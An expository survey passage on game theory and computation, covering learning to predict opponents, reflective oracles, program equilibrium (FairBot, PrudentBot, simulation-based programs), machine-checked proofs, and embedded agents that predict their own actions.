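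In 1993, the economist J. S. Jordan used this kind of argument to show that such shortsighted players can't learn an equilibrium in which they randomize. Foster and Young extend it to players who plan ahead, and who might therefore act to probe or mislead each other. They count a player as having learned to predict if the average squared gap between the player's forecasts and the opponent's actual probabilities shrinks to zero, which allows occasional bad forecasts. In the games they construct, with probability 1, at least one player never learns to predict, and play doesn't come close to a Nash equilibrium by a similar measure.

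This result is very strong, but it depends on exact maximization. The argument would not apply to a player who tossed a coin whenever two acts were almost equally good, and doing so would barely lower their payoff.

Whether to call the result a failure of prediction also depends on whether one wants to know how often people like Ben show heads or what Ben is about to do. An outside observer might see nothing wrong. For example, under *fictitious play*, a rule much like the one in the biased-coin example, each player treats the opponent's past frequencies as a forecast and plays the best response. In games like matching pennies, the long-run frequencies approach the equilibrium even though nobody ever randomizes. Similarly, like the calibrated forecaster who publishes 50% forever, a player can be right on average over all the opponents who might have produced the same history, since some would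 show heads next and others tails. But Foster and Young point out that the player's forecast will be far off for nearly every actual opponent, who has already settled on one side.

### Reflective oracles

All these arguments require players to be either definite or indifferent by coincidence. In 2015, Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano proposed a device that can make players indifferent when consistency requires it.

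In computer science, an *oracle* is an imaginary device that answers questions for a program. A *reflective oracle* answers questions of the form "Does program T, given input x, output 1 with probability greater than p?" The program may toss coins, and it may consult the same oracle, even about itself. For a program that always finishes with a 1 or a 0, the rules are as follows:

- If the probability is greater than p, the oracle answers yes.
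- If the probability is less than p, it answers no.
- If the probability is exactly p, it may answer either way, at random and with any odds.

Some programs never finish, so their probabilities of outputting 1 and 0 add up to less than 1. The oracle assigns the missing probability to one output or divides it between the two.

The obvious way to attack such an oracle is to write a program that queries it about whether the program itself will output 1 with probability greater than 1/2, and then does the opposite of what the oracle predicts. An oracle that had to give a definite answer would fail, because the program would certainly output 0 after a yes and 1 after a no.

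Now let the oracle say yes with probability y, so that the program outputs 1 with probability 1 − y. If y is below 1/2, the program outputs 1 more than half the time, so the rules require y = 1, a contradiction. If y is above 1/2, the rules require y = 0, which is also a contradiction. The only consistent value is y = 1/2, because the program then outputs 1 exactly half the time, and at that threshold the rules allow any y.

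This works for the same reason that Kakutani's fixed-point theorem does. The required answer jumps from yes to no at the threshold, but allowing every value of y there fills the gap, so the curve must cross the diagonal. The same repair works for the city that bans trucks whenever the forecast chance of a jam is above 50%. If the city tossed a coin to decide on the ban when the forecast was exactly 50%, the actual chance of a jam would be halfway between 40% and 60%, so the forecast would be correct.

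A program can't defeat the oracle by asking more questions, either. It can narrow down a probability by asking whether it is above 1/2, then above 1/4 or 3/4, but each question only halves the range. The program sees the oracle's answers but never the odds of getting each one. Leike and colleagues prove that, because these odds are hidden, no one can use a reflective oracle to decide in general whether programs finish. If that were possible, a program could work out the oracle's odds on a question about itself and then do the opposite for certain.

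### How players use the oracle

Suppose Ann has to choose between heads and tails, and her payoffs are between 0 and 1. She can write a program that outputs 1 with probability

½ · [value of heads − value of tails + 1]

and ask the oracle whether this is greater than 1/2. If heads is better, the answer is yes and she shows heads. If tails is better, the answer is no and she shows tails. If they are equally good, the oracle may randomize, and she can follow its answer without losing anything.

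In matching pennies, let a win be worth 1 and a loss 0, and let *p* and *q* be the probabilities that Ann and Ben show heads. Heads is worth *q* to Ann and tails is worth 1 − *q*, so her program outputs 1 with probability *q*. Ben's outputs 1 with probability 1 − *p*. If *q* were above 1/2, Ann would show heads for certain. Then *p* would be 1, and Ben would show tails for certain, so *q* would be 0, contradicting the assumption. Assuming that *q* is below 1/2 also leads to a contradiction, and so does any value of *p* other than 1/2. The only consistent answers have both players showing heads half the time.

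Under the same method, Moriarty would go to Dover 60% of the time, though he still has no preference for the 60–40 mixture. He asks the oracle which station is better. Neither is, so the oracle answers at random, with the only odds that keep his forecast and Holmes's consistent. The chain of predictions still ends in Morgenstern's arbitrary act, but the oracle now makes that choice, and everyone can foresee its odds.

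### What the oracle solves

Leike and colleagues consider the set of all policies that a program with a reflective oracle can follow. This set contains every policy that an ordinary program can follow. Unlike smaller sets, it also contains the best responses to a wide range of priors over its own policies. They also prove that some reflective oracles are *limit-computable*, meaning that an ordinary program can produce a series of approximations that converges to the oracle's answers, although one can never tell how close the latest approximation is.

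Leike and colleagues' main theorem concerns players who don't know what game they are in. A grain of truth isn't enough for a Bayesian player here, because a player who believes that some act might do permanent damage will avoid it forever and may never find out that it was harmless. They therefore use *Thompson sampling*, in which the player picks a hypothesis at random according to its current probability, acts optimally for that hypothesis for a while, and then picks again. This makes the player explore enough to learn. If all players do this in any game that a program could run, the probability that each is playing nearly a best response approaches 1.

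Wyeth and colleagues, including Leike and Taylor, later found that the 2016 paper hadn't fully solved Kalai and Lehrer's original problem. The paper suggested that players who simply maximize, without Thompson sampling, could meet the conditions of the 1993 theorem, but it didn't prove this or construct the right set of policies. It also said players must know that the others are Bayesian, which turns out to be unnecessary.

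The newer paper proves this by constructing a single policy ζ ("zeta") that works like a weighted average of all the policies in the set. For every policy π in the set, there is a positive constant c such that ζ gives every sequence of acts at least c times the probability that π gives it. A player who models each opponent as ζ therefore has a grain of truth about any opponent in the set. Because the set contains ζ, it also contains a best response to ζ, so the others can learn to predict a player who follows that best response. By Kalai and Lehrer's theorem, play approaches that of an approximate Nash equilibrium. In matching pennies between players who care little about the future, both come close to showing heads half the time, even though neither set out to randomize.

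Wyeth and colleagues also extended the oracle from two possible outputs to any finite number, and applied it to an agent that predicts its own future actions (discussed in a later section).

This doesn't contradict Nachbar's result, because the set lacks purity. The programs that can use the oracle can be numbered, and one policy in the set uses the oracle in round t to predict what the t-th program would do, then does the opposite. Every deterministic program on the list disagrees with this policy in at least one round, so the policy needs randomness and the set contains no deterministic version of it. The same diagonal argument makes prediction hard for deterministic players.

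The theorem also avoids Foster and Young's result, for two reasons. First, it covers only payoffs that a program can compute. There are only countably many of these, so a draw from a continuous distribution has zero probability of landing on one. Second, the oracle's choices about programs that never finish affect ζ's exact forecasts. According to Wyeth and colleagues, this is enough to make two acts exactly equal in value. They don't trace how this happens in a particular game, but it must happen in some form, since a strict maximizer that comes to randomize evenly has to be indifferent. The restriction to computable payoffs is natural if payoffs are money measured in whole cents, but if they reflect tastes that vary continuously, the theorem leaves out almost every case.

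### The cost of sharing an oracle

The bigger drawback is that all the players must use the same oracle. Many games have several equilibria, and different oracles can select different ones. The requirement hardly matters in matching pennies, because every reflective oracle has to give the same odds to two players who know each other's programs.

In Nash's example, two players get 1 each if their choices match and −10 each if they don't. One reflective oracle can lead both players to choose the first option, and another can lead both to choose the second. If the players share either oracle, their choices match, because the oracle settles which equilibrium to use before the game begins. If they have different oracles, each correctly works out what the other would do if they shared its oracle, but they don't, so both get −10.

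This fits Hart and Mas-Colell's half-serious conservation law, since the oracle supplies the coordination. The players don't need to know one another's payoffs or policies, but they must consult an oracle that has already selected one of the possible fixed points for all of them.

Wyeth and colleagues admit that this assumption is critical and hard to justify. They find it at least distantly plausible that people reason in something like this way, since people have limited computing power and must stop any chain of "he thinks that I think" somewhere. But this doesn't explain why two strangers would stop it in the same way. They also suggest, more speculatively, that members of a common culture, or the different parts of one mind, might share something like an oracle. That seems reasonable for people deciding which side of the road to drive on. It is harder to believe of Holmes and Moriarty,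 although their game has only one equilibrium.

Agents that can only approximate the oracle still need to share it. Leike and colleagues' procedure starts with rough answers to a few questions, then adds more questions and refines the odds. At each stage it runs the programs for a limited number of steps to check that the answers are consistent. The answers eventually converge, but any real agent has to stop at a finite stage without knowing how much they will still change. Two agents running the same procedure can therefore get different answers to the same question if they stop at different stages.

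## Programs that read or simulate each other

A computer program can predict another program without an oracle, by reading its code or by running it. Suppose Ann and Ben play the Prisoner's Dilemma with the same payoffs as before: 3 each if both cooperate, 1 each if both defect, and, if only one defects, 5 for the defector and 0 for the cooperator. Each player hands in a program, which receives the other program's code and outputs "cooperate" or "defect" for its player. A *program equilibrium* is a Nash equilibrium of this game, meaning a pair of programs where neither player could gain by changing only their own. Researchers call the study of such games *open-source game theory*.

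Even if Ben's program stays the same, his act may change when Ann submits a different program, because his program can read hers. She has to count that response when she compares programs. Her program works as a commitment, like Alice's announced coin toss, but both players commit at once and each commitment can depend on the other. In *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (Filan, 2026), Oesterheld, who has worked on several of the results below, gives the example of a charity that publishes the code it uses to decide on donations. Governments do something similar when their laws fix in advance how they will act.

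The obvious program for Ann runs Ben's program on her own code and copies its move. If she publishes it first, and Ben then chooses between always cooperating and always defecting, he earns 3 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. But if both hand in this program, Ann's runs Ben's, which runs Ann's, and so on, so neither ever outputs anything. A reflective oracle would prevent this loop, but no ordinary program has one. Researchers have found three other ways to prevent it: comparing the code without running it, proving something about it, and running it with a random chance of stopping.

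### Comparing code

The simplest solution is a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it, character for character, and otherwise defects. If both players submit it, each gets 3. If Ben submits a different program, Ann's defects and he gets at most 1, so both players submitting it is a program equilibrium. According to *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022), the program appears in at least four works, from a 1984 paper by R. Preston McAfee to Tennenholtz's *Program Equilibrium* (2004), which gave the concept its name. Tennenholtz traces the idea to von Neumann's work on computers, in which a program is both instructions and a file that other programs can read.

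Tennenholtz also worked out what such programs can achieve in other games. A player's *threat point* is the lowest payoff the others can hold that player to by randomizing independently. In the Prisoner's Dilemma it is 1. He proved that the payoffs of program equilibria are exactly those that the players can produce by randomizing independently and that give each player at least their threat point. To reach any such payoffs, everyone submits the same program, which lists what each player should do and how to punish each player. If all the programs match, each plays its part, and if one differs, the others punish the player who submitted it. Economists had proved similar "folk theorems" for games repeated forever, but program equilibrium needs only one round.

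The theorem allows unequal outcomes. Ann's program might cooperate 60% of the time while Ben's always cooperates, which gives her 3.8 and him 1.8. Ben accepts this because any other program would get him at most 1. But Ben can't end up always cooperating while Ann always defects, because he would get 0.

With this method, both programs defect if their code differs by even an extra space, or if one says "if the programs differ, defect, otherwise cooperate" and the other says "if they match, cooperate, otherwise defect." Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, call the program CliqueBot because it cooperates only with its own clique. Looser tests of the text are easy to fool. Oesterheld recalls an early tournament in which many programs searched their opponents' code for particular words, and the winner contained those words but defected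 anyway.

### Proving that the other program will cooperate

Barasz and colleagues study a program called FairBot, which cooperates if it finds a proof that the other program will cooperate with it, and defects otherwise. The proofs are in Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for whole numbers that can also describe programs once their code is translated into numbers. As long as these axioms prove only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

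Vladimir Slepnev showed that two FairBots cooperate with each other, using a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. The theorem states that if the axioms prove "if P is provable, then P is true," they also prove P. The result is harder to see without the theorem, because mutual defection also seems consistent. If there were no proof that either program cooperates, neither would find one, and both would defect.

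Let A be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates with the second, and B the statement that the second cooperates with the first. Peano arithmetic can prove each of steps 1 to 4.

1. If B is provable, then A is true, because the first FairBot will find the proof and cooperate. Likewise, if A is provable, then B is true.
2. So if A and B are both provable, they are both true.
3. If the combined statement "A and B" is provable, then A and B are each provable.
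4. So if "A and B" is provable, then "A and B" is true.
5. By Löb's theorem, "A and B" is provable. Each program finds a proof that the other cooperates, and both cooperate.

The proof of Löb's theorem uses a self-referential sentence L that is equivalent to "if L is provable, then P." Suppose L is provable. Then the axioms prove "if L is provable, then P," and they also prove that L is provable, since the proof of L can be checked within the system. So they prove P. This argument is itself provable, so the axioms prove "if L is provable, then P is provable." Combined with the assumption "if P is provable, then P," this gives "if L is provable, then P," which is equivalent to L. So L is provable, and P follows.

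This argument does not depend on cooperation being good for anyone. By the same reasoning, a program that defects if it can prove the other will defect, and otherwise cooperates, will defect against a copy of itself. Filan compares choosing what to prove to setting up a self-fulfilling prophecy, where it is better to pick the good one. A related program, which cooperates if it can prove "if I cooperate, the other program will too," needs a simpler proof. Against a copy of itself, the proof is trivial because both halves of that sentence are the same statement.

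FairBots cooperate with each other even if they are written in different programming languages, and in many cases even if they use different axioms. But FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, so it earns 3 when it could have earned 5 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues think this is a mistake. They point out that a cold virus "cooperates" with its host by not making him sicker, yet people don't feel obliged to repay it by infecting their friends.

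PrudentBot, an alternative to FairBot, cooperates only if it can also prove that the other program would defect against a constant defector. Proving this about FairBot means proving that FairBot's search fails, which requires assuming that Peano arithmetic is consistent. Kurt Gödel showed that a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency, so PrudentBot takes the consistency of Peano arithmetic as an extra axiom for this check. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, and defects against programs that always cooperate.

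No program does best against every opponent, because for any program X, someone could write an opponent that cooperates with every program except X. Barasz and colleagues looked for a weaker sense in which PrudentBot might be optimal and didn't find one.

The programs described so far search through all possible proofs, which no real program can do. In 2019 Andrew Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. Two FairBots that search only up to a maximum proof length still cooperate if both their limits are large enough, even if the limits differ. When k is large, a proof about a search limited to k characters can itself fit within k characters, because it reasons about the search without carrying it out, and writing down the number k takes only about log k characters.

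A more practical difficulty is that the other program may be easy to run but too opaque to prove anything about. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, give a large neural network as an example.

### Simulating with a random stop

In *Robust program equilibrium*, Oesterheld (2018) repairs the program that copies its opponent by having it cooperate outright with some small probability *e*. Otherwise it runs the opponent's program, with its own code as input, and copies the result. When two of these programs meet, each simulation has a chance *e* of being the last, so the chain ends with probability 1, after an average of (1 − *e*)/*e* simulations, or 9 when *e* = 0.1. The last program in the chain cooperates and every program above it copies that, so both players always cooperate.

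Oesterheld compares this to tit for tat in a repeated game, with each simulation standing for an earlier round. His program also cooperates with provers. If Ann submits FairBot and Ben submits Oesterheld's program, the two programs cooperate and form an equilibrium, according to Oesterheld's *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022).

A constant defector gets 5 with probability *e* and 1 otherwise, for an average of 1 + 4e. This is less than the 3 it could have had by cooperating whenever *e* is below 1/2. But Ben could also hand in a program that cooperates only some of the time. If it cooperates with probability *q*, Ann's program cooperates with probability e + (1 − e)q, and Ben expects

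1 + 4e + (3 − 5e)q − (1 − e)q²

With *e* = 0.4, he does best at *q* = 5/6, which earns him about 3.02. Full cooperation is his best reply only if *e* is at most 1/3. Ann's only reason to choose such a large *e* is that a smaller one makes her program run longer.

The method fails with three players. Suppose each program runs both of the others with probability 1 − *e*. If *e* is below 1/2, the simulations multiply faster than they stop, and the chance that they all finish is *e*/(1 − *e*), or 1 in 9 when *e* = 0.1.

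Cooper and colleagues solve this by making all the programs stop together. The programs share an endless list of random numbers between 0 and 1, and each counts how many come before the first number below *e*. If the count is zero, the program makes its opening move. Otherwise, it runs all the programs, including itself, on the same list with numbers removed from the front. The simulated programs therefore have lower counts, so the simulations eventually end. The program treats the results as earlier rounds of a repeated game and responds to them as a player in that game would. The number of simulations grows exponentially with the count, but most are duplicates, so a program that stores its results finishes in a reasonable time.

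With this shared list, simulation can sustain any payoffs that the players could produce by randomizing jointly, as long as each player gets strictly more than their threat point. This covers almost everything that comparing code achieves, and adds payoffs that require joint randomization.

Without shared randomness it falls short. Cooper and colleagues show this with an example of three pirates who have 30 gold pieces. If all of them cooperate, each gets 10. A pirate who defects takes 14 and leaves nothing for those who cooperate, but at most two pirates can succeed at this. A pirate can also hire a lawyer. Two lawyers can force a split in which everyone gets 9, but a single lawyer can't stop a defector, so the other two pirates must both hire lawyers to punish pirate 1 for defecting.

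If the programs share their random numbers, both of the others notice the defection at once, and pirate 1 gets 9 instead of 10. If they don't, suppose pirate 1 defects with probability 3/4. It can arrange for all the runs that any one program makes of it to come out the same way, so simulating it repeatedly doesn't help. Each of the others then notices with probability at most 3/4, and they notice independently, so both hire lawyers at most 9/16 of the time. Pirate 1 averages at least

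9/16 × 9 + 7/16 × (1/4 × 10 + 3/4 × 14) = 10.75

The others could instead respond by defecting, but pirate 1 is first in line and would still average more than 10. Cooper and colleagues prove that programs cannot sustain the equal split here if they learn about one another only by running each other and don't punish anyone by refusing to halt. Programs that compare code can sustain it. Independent randomness is enough in games where each player's act changes everyone's payoff by a fixed amount, whatever the others do.

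### When simulation helps and when it backfires

Sometimes only one player can simulate the other. In a trust game from Cooper and colleagues, an investor has $3 and can keep it or send it to a trustee. If sent, the money doubles to $6, and the trustee either keeps it all or returns $4. Without simulation, the trustee would keep everything, so the investor sends nothing. If the investor can run the trustee's program first, the trustee has a reason to submit one that returns $4. The investor then ends up with $4 instead of $3, and the trustee with $2 instead of nothing.

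However, the investor should run the trustee's program twice. If the program is greedy with probability *q* and the investor sends the money after seeing one fair result, the trustee expects (1 − q)(2 + 4q). This is highest at q = 1/4, where it equals 2.25, so the trustee earns more by sometimes being greedy. If the investor requires two fair results from independent runs, the trustee expects (1 − q)²(2 + 4q), which is highest at q = 0.

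The power to simulate can also hurt the player who has it. Suppose that in the mineral-water market firm 2 can run firm 1's program and always sells the most profitable amount in response. Firm 1 can then act as the leader in Stackelberg's market, which leaves firm 2 with a profit of 9 instead of its equilibrium profit of 16. Firm 2 loses because firm 1 can count on it to sell less when firm 1 sells more. Firm 2 would do better with a published program that sells 3 units if firm 1 sells 3 and floods the market with 12 otherwise. Firm 1 would then sell 3, and each firm would earn 18.

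Vojtěch Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer have studied games in which one player can simulate another but gives up some payoff to do so. They have also studied games in which players share a device that simulates the whole interaction, usually including the simulated players' own access to such a device. Cooper and colleagues note that this device yields a full folk theorem, and that their own programs, which use shared randomness, achieve roughly the same result without it.

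### Programs made of numbers

Engineers train modern learning systems by adjusting continuous parameters, which don't look much like "if the programs match, cooperate." Todorov, ten Napel and Müller (2026), in *Parametric Open Source Games*, describe each player by a single number θ. Ann's probability of cooperating is

σ(θ_Ann + γ θ_Ben), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x))

and Ben's is the same with the names exchanged. The *coupling* γ measures how strongly each player's behavior depends on the other's parameter. Each player then climbs the gradient of their own payoff.

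Suppose both parameters start at 0, so that each player cooperates half the time. If Ann raises θ_Ann slightly, her probability of cooperating rises, and Ben's rises γ times as much. At this point, her expected payoff falls by 1.5 per unit increase in her own probability and rises by 3.5 per unit increase in Ben's. She therefore gains by raising her parameter if 3.5γ > 1.5, or γ > 3/7. Selfish learning initially moves toward defection below that threshold and toward cooperation above it. In simulations of four standard games, Todorov and colleagues found that the switch from defection to cooperation happened close to the predicted value.

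The threshold only describes the direction of the first steps. Testing whether full cooperation is an equilibrium requires holding Ben's parameter at its maximum and checking Ann's payoff over her whole range. With some weaker couplings, full cooperation is not an equilibrium.

The model also assumes much of what a program equilibrium has to explain. Because γ is fixed, Ann can't choose to ignore Ben's parameter, whereas a player in Tennenholtz's game can always submit a program that always defects. Todorov and colleagues partly address this by having neural networks learn the coupling too. Networks that started with coupling above the threshold learned to cooperate, but those that started with none didn't reliably do so.

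### Machine-checked results

Proofs about programs that prove things about each other are easy to get wrong. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the theory in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* using Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. Their DupocBot ("defect unless proof of cooperation") is FairBot with a limit of k symbols per proof. CupodBot ("cooperate unless proof of defection") is the same program with cooperation and defection swapped.

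The outcome of DupocBot against CupodBot was an open problem until Duclaux and colleagues solved it using the symmetry between the two acts. Their axioms treat "cooperate" and "defect" alike, so exchanging the two words throughout a proof gives another valid proof of the same length. Exchanging them in both programs therefore reverses what each program does. The exchange also turns DupocBot into CupodBot and vice versa, which gives the same match with the players' places swapped, so the two programs must choose opposite acts. Since DupocBot never cooperates with a defector, it must defect and CupodBot must cooperate. In the particular proof system they use, this holds for every k.

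They also corrected an earlier claim about a program that defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, the other will defect." Once k is large enough, this program defects against every opponent, though Critch and two co-authors had stated that it cooperates with a program that always cooperates. If the program can prove the sentence, it defects, which makes "I cooperate" false and the sentence trivially true. The sentence is therefore true if it is provable, so by Löb's theorem it is provable.

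Some matches remain undecided because a program may need to prove that another program's search fails, and that proof can be longer than the limit on the search. For example, a program might search for a proof, at most k symbols long, that it will defect against itself, then cooperate if it finds one and defect if it doesn't. It can't find one, because it would then cooperate and the proven statement would be false, so it defects. If every failed search had a proof of its failure within k symbols, there would be a proof of that length that this program defects, and its search would have found that proof.

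DupocBot cooperates only if it can prove in time that its opponent will cooperate. Suppose the opponent searches for a proof that it is facing CupodBot, defects if it finds one, and cooperates otherwise. This opponent cooperates with DupocBot, but only because its search fails. Whether DupocBot can prove in time that the opponent will cooperate depends on an unsolved question in logic about how long a proof system's proof must be to show that none of the system's proofs up to a given length leads to a contradiction.

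### Seeing only part of the code

Players rarely see each other's code in full. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, each program receives only a number that measures how similar the other program is to it. Duclaux and colleagues generalize this by giving each program a probability distribution over the programs it might be facing. A *transparency map* determines which distribution each actual program produces. If the map puts all the probability on the true program, the result is Tennenholtz's game. If every program produces the same distribution, choosing a program amounts to choosing an act.

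Duclaux and colleagues say that a player has *undetectable deviations* if, for any program the player might submit and any information that program might receive, the player could substitute a program that looks the same to the opponent and takes any act the player likes. They prove that if both players have undetectable deviations, the outcomes of program equilibria without randomizing are exactly the ordinary Nash equilibria without randomizing. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the only such outcome is mutual defection. If both players cooperated, Ann could switch to a defecting program that Ben's program can't tell from the original, and she would get 5 instead of 3.

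The condition covers cases where the players see a great deal. Suppose Ben's program can see how Ann's program behaves on a long list of test inputs. If the input in the real game isn't on the list, Ann can submit a program that passes every test and then defects. Seeing more helps Ben only if some of what his program sees depends on what Ann's will actually do. Duclaux and colleagues leave open whether giving the players more information always preserves the outcomes that were possible with less.

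### Which equilibrium?

Mutual defection is still an equilibrium when the programs can read each other completely. If Ben submits a program that always defects, Ann can do no better than to submit one too. Duclaux and colleagues worked out all the equilibria of a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each player picks from the same eight programs, including DupocBot and CupodBot. For two pairings that depend on the unsolved question in logic, they assumed that the necessary proof is too long. The equilibria fall into three groups. In one, both players always cooperate, and in another, both always defect. In the third, they both cooperate with probability 11/18.

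Programs that respond to behavior instead of text make it easier for players to cooperate without first agreeing on the code, but nobody has defined exactly what makes an equilibrium robust. Oesterheld told Filan that a game theorist who saw his work with Cooper and Conitzer found the lack of a definition strange. Part of the difficulty is deciding how to treat small departures from cooperation. If Ben's program cooperates 95% of the time, it isn't obvious how often Ann's should defect.

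Players who want different equilibria have a harder problem. Suppose Ann submits a program that gives her 3.8 and Ben 1.8, while Ben submits the same program with the payoffs reversed. Either program would form an equilibrium if both players submitted it. Because the two programs don't match, both defect and each player gets 1. Barasz and colleagues point out that proof-based programs don't avoid this, because the natural versions of FairBot and PrudentBot leave players with a bargaining problem in games with several good outcomes. They expect the problem to be harder still when three programs must divide a prize by majority vote and lose it if no majority agrees.

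## Agents that are part of the world they model

A program that can read its opponent's code can often read its own, and may then predict its choice before making it. Ordinary optimization doesn't account for this. Demski and Garrabrant illustrate the difficulty with two characters, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei plays a video game from outside it, so he can ask what score each button press would yield and pick the best one. Emmy lives inside the environment she wants to improve. Her choice is itself a fact about that environment, and only one of her possible acts will happen. She therefore has no function from acts to outcomes to maximize, and it isn't clear what it means for her to choose an act that is better than the others.

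### Taking the $5

Suppose an agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill and cares only about money. Demski and Garrabrant describe a sensible-looking program that takes the $5.

The program has access to its own code and the code of its small universe, which pays out whichever bill the program takes. It searches at length for proofs of statements like "if I take the $5, I get x, and if I take the $10, I get y," where x and y can be 0, 5 or 10. If it proves one in which x is greater than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10. One would expect it to find no proof that makes it take the $5. But let P be the statement "if I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get $0."

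1. Suppose P is provable. Given enough time, the program finds a proof and takes the $5.
2. The first half of P is then true, because the universe pays $5. The second half is true too, because logic counts a conditional as true when its "if" part is false, and the program doesn't take the $10.
3. So if P is provable, P is true. The program's axioms are strong enough to prove this.
4. By Löb's theorem, which also makes two FairBots cooperate, P is provable. The program finds a proof and takes the $5.

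Every step is valid. P is true, but only because the program acts on it, and more thinking doesn't help.

Agents that use probabilities have a similar problem. To find the expected payoff given an act, they divide by the probability of the act, and if they are sure they won't perform it, the result is 0/0. If they are slightly unsure, they can do the division, but the answer can still be unreasonable. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent that almost always takes the left path and would go right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. It expects going right to end badly because a damaged agent would do many foolish things, so it keeps going left.

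One remedy is to make the agent try each act occasionally, at moments it can't predict. It would soon learn that taking the $10 yields $10. But this shows only what happens when it performs the act unexpectedly. Suppose the agent applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can read its code. A rare, random theft might do the agent no harm, but the interviewer would reject it if its policy were to steal. Its experiments measure V(q, p), the payoff of a new policy q while others still respond to its old policy p, but it needs to know V(q, q), the payoff when others respond to q.

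### Copies and blurred boundaries

A designer can avoid the five-and-ten problem for a lone agent by separating the agent from its world. The designer describes everything except the agent, leaves its action unspecified, and then sets that action first to "$5" and then to "$10." This turns Emmy's problem, choosing from inside the world, back into Alexei's, choosing from outside it. Anyone who states a decision problem in the usual way has already made this separation, but Demski and Garrabrant point out that an agent can't see from the inside where to make it.

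Other agents make it unclear where to draw the boundary between an agent and its environment. If the world contains an exact copy of the agent, or a predictor that runs a model of it, then facts about the agent's code are also facts about the rest of the world. Suppose the agent imagines cooperating while its copy, with the same code and information, defects. It is then imagining that one deterministic program gives two different outputs for the same input. If it imagines both cooperating, it is treating another player's move as its own.

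The second option is attractive for exact copies, but most other agents are only somewhat similar, and nobody has a general rule for how fast an agent's "control" over them should fall as similarity decreases. The agent also can't avoid the question by refusing to think about itself, because to predict someone who is predicting it, it has to consider what they will conclude about it.

### Predicting one's own acts

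*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) keeps the agent in the model and makes it uncertain about itself. The agent has beliefs about whole *universes*. A universe λ assigns a probability to every sequence of the agent's actions and *percepts* (whatever it observes, including its rewards), so it describes the agent's own policy along with everything the agent interacts with. The agent doesn't know which universe it is in, so it doesn't know its own policy either. It gives each universe a weight w(λ) and uses the weighted average, ρ, to predict both its next action and its next percept.

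An ordinary Bayesian learner changes its weights only when a percept arrives. This agent also learns from its own act *a*, after a history *h*:

w(λ | h, a) = w(λ | h) · λ(a | h) / ρ(a | h)

Universes in which it was likely to do *a* gain weight. It then uses the new weights to predict the next percept *e*:

ρ(e | h, a) = Σ_λ w(λ | h, a) · λ(e | h, a)

The agent makes this prediction for every available act and follows the policy with the highest expected payoff, which Meulemans and colleagues call an *embedded best response*. This is evidential decision theory applied at each step of a long sequence. An act can affect the prediction by causing something or by providing evidence about which universe the agent is in. The evidence matters only if the agent's beliefs are *coupled*, meaning that it believes its policy and environment are correlated. Without coupling, it behaves exactly like an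 ordinary Bayesian agent.

Self-AIXI, an earlier design to which Wyeth and colleagues applied their extended oracle, also predicts its own actions but keeps its beliefs about itself separate from its beliefs about the environment. It looks one step ahead and assumes that it will then act as it predicts. As it learns to predict its own one-step improvements, it effectively looks two steps ahead, then three, and so on. Meulemans and colleagues prove that this lookahead can stop growing. They construct a case where agents that look a fixed number of steps ahead and favor simple hypotheses never converge to the best response, even though their hypotheses include the truth.

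### A game between possible copies

Suppose two of these agents play the Prisoner's Dilemma repeatedly and care only about the current round. In the version Meulemans and colleagues use, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Defecting therefore earns exactly 1 more than cooperating, whatever the other player does.

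Each agent starts with probability α that the other is an exact copy of it, and probability 1 − α that the other's policy is an independent draw from some distribution over deterministic policies. The two are copies, but they don't know this. Let *s* be an agent's current probability that the other is a copy. If the agent switches from defection to cooperation, its probability that the other cooperates rises by *s*. This raises its expected payoff by 2*s*, while the switch itself lowers it by 1, so the agent cooperates when *s* is above 1/2.

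The agents learn about *s* from their shared history. Copies always make the same move, while an unrelated player would probably have done something different by now. If m is the prior probability that an unrelated player would have made all the moves seen so far, then

s = α / (α + (1 − α)m)

For example, suppose α is 0.25 and 20% of unrelated players would defect forever against a defector. Each of the others has a 50% chance of cooperating in any round if they haven't already done so.

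| Mutual defections so far | m | Probability of a copy | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 1.10 | 1.60 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.36 | 1.14 | 1.43 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.45 | 1.18 | 1.27 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.53 | 1.21 | 1.16 |

Both agents defect three times and then cooperate. After seeing the other switch in the same round, each agent raises its probability that the other is a copy of itself to 87%, and both cooperate forever.

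With a lower α, the agents may never start cooperating. Since m stays at or above 0.2 while they defect, *s* can exceed 1/2 only if α is greater than 0.2/1.2, or 1/6. At α = 0.15, the probability of a copy levels off at about 47%, so the agents defect forever even though they are still copies.

### Subjective and objective equilibria

Neither player in this game ends up at a Nash equilibrium when they cooperate, so Meulemans and colleagues define new kinds of equilibrium. In an *ε-subjective embedded equilibrium*, two things hold for each agent:

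- Its policy is an embedded best response to its own ρ.
- The probability that ρ gives to any event differs from the true probability by at most ε.

In the exact version, ε is zero, so an agent certain to cooperate gives defecting a probability of zero, and conditioning on defection gives 0/0, as in the five-and-ten problem. Meulemans and colleagues avoid this by taking a limit. Suppose the agent assigns probability 1 − δ to both players cooperating and δ to both defecting. Given that it defects, the probability that the other defects is δ/δ = 1, however small δ is. They keep this value when δ reaches zero and call the result a *conditional completion*. The agent now expects 2 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so mutual cooperation is a subjective embedded equilibrium of a single round.

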